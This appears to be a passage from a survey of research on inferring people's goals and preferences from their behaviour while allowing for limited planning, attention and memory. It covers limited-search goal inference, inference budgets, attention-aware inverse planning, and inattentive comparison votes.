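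A learner that allows only for noise can't easily explain this, because someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. A learner that models Alice as naive can infer that the café is worth two to three times as much to her as a donut. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked on to the café.

In one test, a person ate at a donut shop in two episodes and took a long route to a café in a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is consistent with both the program's figure and an even split. In another test, 120 people rated explanations of single episodes and gave the highest ratings to those about giving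 in to temptation or avoiding it.

The people in these episodes were invented, so they had no true preferences for the program to recover. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as the standard instead, because people are practised at interpreting one another's behaviour in everyday situations. They also call for alternatives to this standard. A program that matched human judgment perfectly would share any mistake that most people make. The comparison also provides little evidence about limits on computation, since even the naive person plans all the way to the café.

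### Searching with a random budget

Four years before *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposed a resource-rational prior, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, had built a working system that models the limit itself. The simulated person has one goal from a known list, such as reaching a blue gem behind locked doors. She repeats four steps:

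1. She draws a budget at random, which is the number of situations she will consider before she acts.
2. She searches from where she is, mostly considering situations that seem to lie on a short route to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, she adopts the plan that leads to the last situation she considered.
4. She follows that plan without further thought until it ends or something unexpected happens.

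In the second step, she considers situation s next with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ). Here f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and γ sets how random her search is. The formula resembles Boltzmann rationality, but the noise is in her planning, and she carries out the resulting plan exactly. With the settings in the main tests, the budget averages 38 situations.

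This person can fail permanently because each key opens one door and then disappears. With a small planning budget, she may use her first key on the nearest door because that brings her closer to the blue gem, and discover too late that she needed to collect other keys first. An observer who assumes that people only pursue goals they can reach would conclude that she never wanted the blue gem.

To infer her goal, the observer runs many copies of the program, each with its own guess at the goal and its own partial plan. As she moves, he gives more weight to the copies whose plans match her actions. Each copy plans further only when its plan has run out. His probability that she wants the blue gem is the share of the total weight on copies with that goal. The main tests used ten copies per goal.

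### Comparing the search model with Boltzmann rationality

The rival method assumed Boltzmann rationality and computed a full policy for each goal. Several puzzles were too large for this, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two approximate versions. One sampled situations at random. The other knew in advance which situations the person would pass through, which no real observer could know. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three-quarters of the way through the person's actions, and the average computing time per action:

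| Puzzle | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than guessing on the gem and server puzzles. But it beat the limited-search method on the small taxi puzzle, where it could finish its calculations, and with advance knowledge it beat that method on all four puzzles. The limited-search method's advantage therefore seems to come more from avoiding a calculation the learner can't complete than from a better account of mistakes.

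The limited-search method did better early on. A quarter of the way through, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann method with advance knowledge. If people carry out their plans exactly, a few moves can be strong evidence of the whole plan.

The researchers knew the true goals because they had generated the behaviour, partly with perfect planners and partly with the limited-search program. The limited-search behaviour favours their method, which assumes that people plan exactly as that program does. With behaviour from five real people, the method still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for gems and 73% for blocks.

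Eight other people watched ten of the gem puzzles and estimated the goal. Their estimates correlated more closely with those of the limited-search method (0.89) than with those of the Boltzmann method (0.51). In one puzzle, the simulated person turned back to fetch a second key, which only made sense if she wanted the blue gem. The viewers and the limited-search method then switched their estimates to blue. The Boltzmann method still favoured yellow, because it treats retracing one's steps as fairly likely noise.

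All these tests concern which goal from a short list someone has. They do not measure how much she wants it compared with other things, which an assistant would need to know if getting the gem took an hour of her time.

### Inferring how far ahead people look

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the amount of planning as well. In their model, people share a reward function R, but each person has her own probabilities for how much she plans. Before each choice she draws a budget b, runs a planning method for b steps and chooses using the result. The probability of action a is therefore

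P(a) = Σ P(b) · P(a | R, b)

where the sum runs over all budgets. The learner looks for the reward function and budget probabilities that make the observed choices most likely.

A single planning run can often give the answers for every budget in the sum. Many planning methods are anytime algorithms, which improve one answer step by step and can stop at any point. A program that has searched 19 moves ahead needs only one more step to search 20 ahead, so a run to 20 also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

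The first test simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits worth different amounts. The method predicted 44% of their moves correctly in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model in which everyone looks 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the planning depths almost perfectly, while the fitted Boltzmann parameter barely differed between people who looked 1 move ahead and people who looked 20.

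Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining wrong predictions came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards, but some must also have come from the randomness in the simulated choices. If their explanation is even partly right, the method inferred people's limits more accurately than their preferences.

The second test used 948 games between real people. A speaker described one of three coloured patches, and a listener had to pick it. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch was a better match for "purple". Here the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret or choose words. The intended patch was known, so inferences about what the speaker meant could be checked against it.

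Modelling the budget made almost no difference to how often the method identified the intended patch. With players grouped by skill, it was correct 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With games grouped by difficulty, it scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann version 83.5%. A model that interpreted every description literally scored 83.3%. The inferred budgets did make sense, since the weakest players appeared to speak literally and the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener.

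In the third test, on chess, the model assumed that everyone wanted to win. It predicted 44.2% of human moves. A rival model that varied a different setting of the same search method predicted 43.8%, and a network that imitated human moves without any search predicted 42.1%. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. This is good evidence that the budgets measure thinking, but it can't show whether they help infer what people want.

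### A budget for the two paths

A simple version of this method applies to the woman choosing between 3 now and 1 now with x later. She sometimes compares only the immediate rewards and sometimes looks at both steps. With β = 1, she takes the path with 3 now 88% of the time when she compares only the immediate rewards. Over many choices, she takes each path equally often.

A Boltzmann learner that assumes she always looks ahead infers that the paths are equally good, so x is 2. If she actually looks ahead half the time, x is 4, because she then takes path one 88% of the time when she doesn't look ahead and 12% when she does. Other combinations fit just as well:

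| Share of choices in which she looks ahead | Value of x |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 43% | about 10 |

Modelling the budget removes a false certainty but doesn't determine x. For that, the learner needs another choice in which the later reward is already known. If that reward is worth 4 to her and she again splits her choices evenly, she must look ahead half the time. The learner can then return to the first choice and infer that x is 4.

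This works only if she looks ahead equally often in both choices. If she looks ahead more often in the second, the learner will overestimate her foresight and underestimate x. In the mazes, positions at different distances from the exits provided the extra evidence, and each simulated person always planned to the same depth.

### What a driver overlooks

A person may plan far ahead and still leave something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from value-guided construal, the theory that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. They add habits of attention, so a driver who has rarely seen ice may tend to leave it out of her picture. Her probability of using a picture C is proportional to

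exp(usefulness of C − number of objects in C + habits favouring C)

The learner adds up the probability of the person's route over all the pictures she might have used, and finds the habits that make the route most likely.

The first tests used a small grid. Drivers gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty but made them slip 40% of the time. The learner was given all this information and had to infer the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers. Its inferences were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually notice one whatever their habits, so their driving rarely reveals those habits.

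The researchers then applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to the same kind of behaviour, assuming that the driver noticed everything. The method started with the correct rewards and could adjust her noise and discount rate and add bonuses for driving on ice. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting imitation mostly avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal. A designer could at least tell from this poor fit that something was wrong, unlike from the close but uninformative fit that a Boltzmann model gave for severely short-sighted people.

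Banerjee and colleagues placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving from each was enough to estimate the drivers' habits reliably. The researchers again told the learner what the drivers wanted. They left for future work both inferring rewards and habits together and testing the method on human drivers.

### What a person has forgotten

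Someone who checks the same drawer three times for her phone may have forgotten the earlier checks, though she may look irrational or as if she enjoys checking drawers. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski) models people who choose well given what they remember but lose memories over time.

The test uses a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, each memory of seeing the object disappears with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, the memory of one sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while the chance that at least one of three such memories lasts that long is 52%. Simulated people with θ = 0.4 learned to look for longer before leaving the room. Those with θ = 0.7 went back to check again, and those with θ = 1 guessed without looking.

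The observer keeps a set of guesses at θ and, for each one, a set of guesses at what the person currently remembers. After each action, he gives more weight to the combinations under which that action was likely. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was under 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind people of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It rarely offered help to people with good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and usually told the most forgetful where to go.

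The assistant was given the reward's location and the fact that everyone wanted to reach it. A system in a home would have to infer whether someone checking a drawer was looking for their phone or for something else.

### Choosing tasks that reveal the limits

An observer could measure a person's limits in a task where he knows what she wants, then use them to interpret her other choices. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) studies which tasks are best for this. In its experiments, a simulated person faces a branching tree of hidden numbers. She can reveal as many as she likes, losing one point for each, before she chooses a path and collects the numbers on it.

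The simulated people planned one, two or three levels ahead and remembered the last two or the last five numbers they had revealed, which gives six combinations. On a tree with two levels, all six produced the same behaviour, so the observer could only guess. The observer identified the right combination 65% of the time with three levels and 88% with five. However, larger trees required more clicks and usually gave less information per click.

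The method chooses a task by its expected information gain, which is how much the observer's uncertainty should fall once he sees the results. The chosen task isn't always the one in which he guesses right most often. For example, people who planned one level ahead and remembered two numbers were easiest to identify on the smallest tree, because his best guess there happened to be correct for them.

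In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how effortful different people find planning. Their results suggest that people who find it harder to consider future outcomes may also show more present bias and act without planning more often.

A limit measured in one task may not apply to others. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that people's strategic reasoning varies greatly with the situation. Someone who plans three levels ahead in a task that deducts a point for every click may plan further when buying a house.

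### Comparisons made with little attention

People who compare two answers from a language model usually leave much less evidence than people moving through a maze. Xing assumes that the log odds of choosing one answer over the other are

η + β·Δ

where Δ is how much better the first answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the judge pays, and η is a default, such as a liking for familiar formats. Besides the low attention that can make a large difference look small, a learner now has to allow for defaults. If the log odds are 1 and β is 1, the first answer might be better by 1 with no default, or worse by 1 with a default of 2.

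Even without defaults, uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example adapted from Xing, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are much easier to see next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so a standard reward function fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B first.

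Inattention also makes votes less informative. In the earlier example of hurried judges, one answer was better by 4 and β was 0.05. By Xing's formula, a learner given both numbers, but not told which answer is better, needs at least about 80 votes to identify the better answer with 95% reliability. Halving β would quadruple this minimum.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. No single scale of quality can explain the excess. But the best scale predicted the votes nearly as well as any model could, and the cycles might come from mixing people with different tastes or questions on different subjects, rather than from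 uneven attention.

A second dataset shows that response times could help. Twenty-five people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. Their choices revealed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer. Response times carried some information about the size of the difference, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A learner could use such data to tell a near-tie from a large difference that judges had failed to notice, though judging angles is much simpler than judging essays.

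### Predicting behaviour and recovering preferences

The studies measured different things, and only some scored how well a method found out what people wanted:

| Study | Source of the behaviour | What the researchers scored | True wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Invented episodes | Agreement with human judges | None existed |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Simulations and five people | The person's goal, from a list | Known |
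| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Simulations | Next move and planning depth | Known |
| Jacob and colleagues, colours | People | The intended colour | Known |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | People | Next move | Assumed |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Simulations | Habits of attention | Given to the learner |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulations | Rate of forgetting | Given to the learner |
| Dubey and colleagues | Simulations | Planning depth and memory | Given to the learner |
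| Xing, Chatbot Arena | People | Fit of a single scale of quality | Unknown |

Of the tests here, only the goal puzzles and the colour game checked inferred preferences against a known answer. Modelling limited planning clearly helped in the goal puzzles when ordinary planning was too slow, but made no real difference in the colour game.

A model can predict people's choices accurately without knowledge of what they want. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a neural network trained on a dataset of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. It predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. A network can do this without distinguishing a dislike of risk from a mistake in arithmetic.

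A model can also describe a person's limits without inferring what she wants. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework in which the researcher decides which parts of a model to fix and which to learn. In its main example, a person maximises her reward minus penalties for letting her decisions and beliefs depart from her defaults. A researcher who fixes the reward can learn the size of these penalties, and so describe how flexibly the person pursues that reward. If the researcher fixed a different reward, the same person might appear more or less flexible.

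For some people, even perfect prediction of their choices reveals only part of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a woman who is still finding out which option she likes best and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In the long run, an observer can identify her favourite simply by assuming it is her most recent choice. But the paper proves that no method is guaranteed to learn how she values the other options, because she may stop choosing them. If she keeps choosing with a known amount of Boltzmann noise while her estimates improve, the frequencies of her choices eventually reveal how much all the options differ in value to her.

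### The cost of running a planner backwards

Inverse planning can take far more computation than planning, because the learner has to work out what a person would do under each hypothesis about her, and there may be a great many hypotheses. A learner that assumes perfect planning must also find the perfect plan under each hypothesis, even though the person couldn't find it herself.

Assuming that people make short plans reduces the learner's computation, because the learner can make short plans too. If a person has three possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of moves. If she plans five steps, carries them out and then plans again, she considers 243 sequences each time, or 972 in all. A learner that simulates her planning also considers 972 sequences for each goal it tests. It can extend each simulated plan after observing what she does, so it never has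 to plan for situations that don't arise. In the gem puzzle, the limited-search method visited about 2,100 situations, while the Boltzmann method sampled 250,000 without finding usable policies.

Other shortcuts apply only to part of the problem. An anytime algorithm lets the learner test many planning depths in one run, but it must be rerun for each reward function. Zhu and colleagues computed in advance the best policy for each rate of forgetting, which was practical because they had only one reward function. With 11 rates and 64 possible reward functions, they would have needed 704 policies.

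Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the exact calculation. The network correctly ranked the tasks by how informative they were, but on the best task it identified the right combination of planning depth and memory only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for exact inference in a separate test.

No such shortcut is likely to work in every case, because the Bayesian calculations behind inverse planning are intractable in general, even to approximate. The theory that people understand one another by inverse planning therefore faces the objection that van Rooij raised against other theories of thinking. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem for goal inference. It can help to restrict the possible goals to a short list, as in the puzzles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that 18-month-old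 infants offer help to adults whose plans have failed, so some everyday cases must be manageable.
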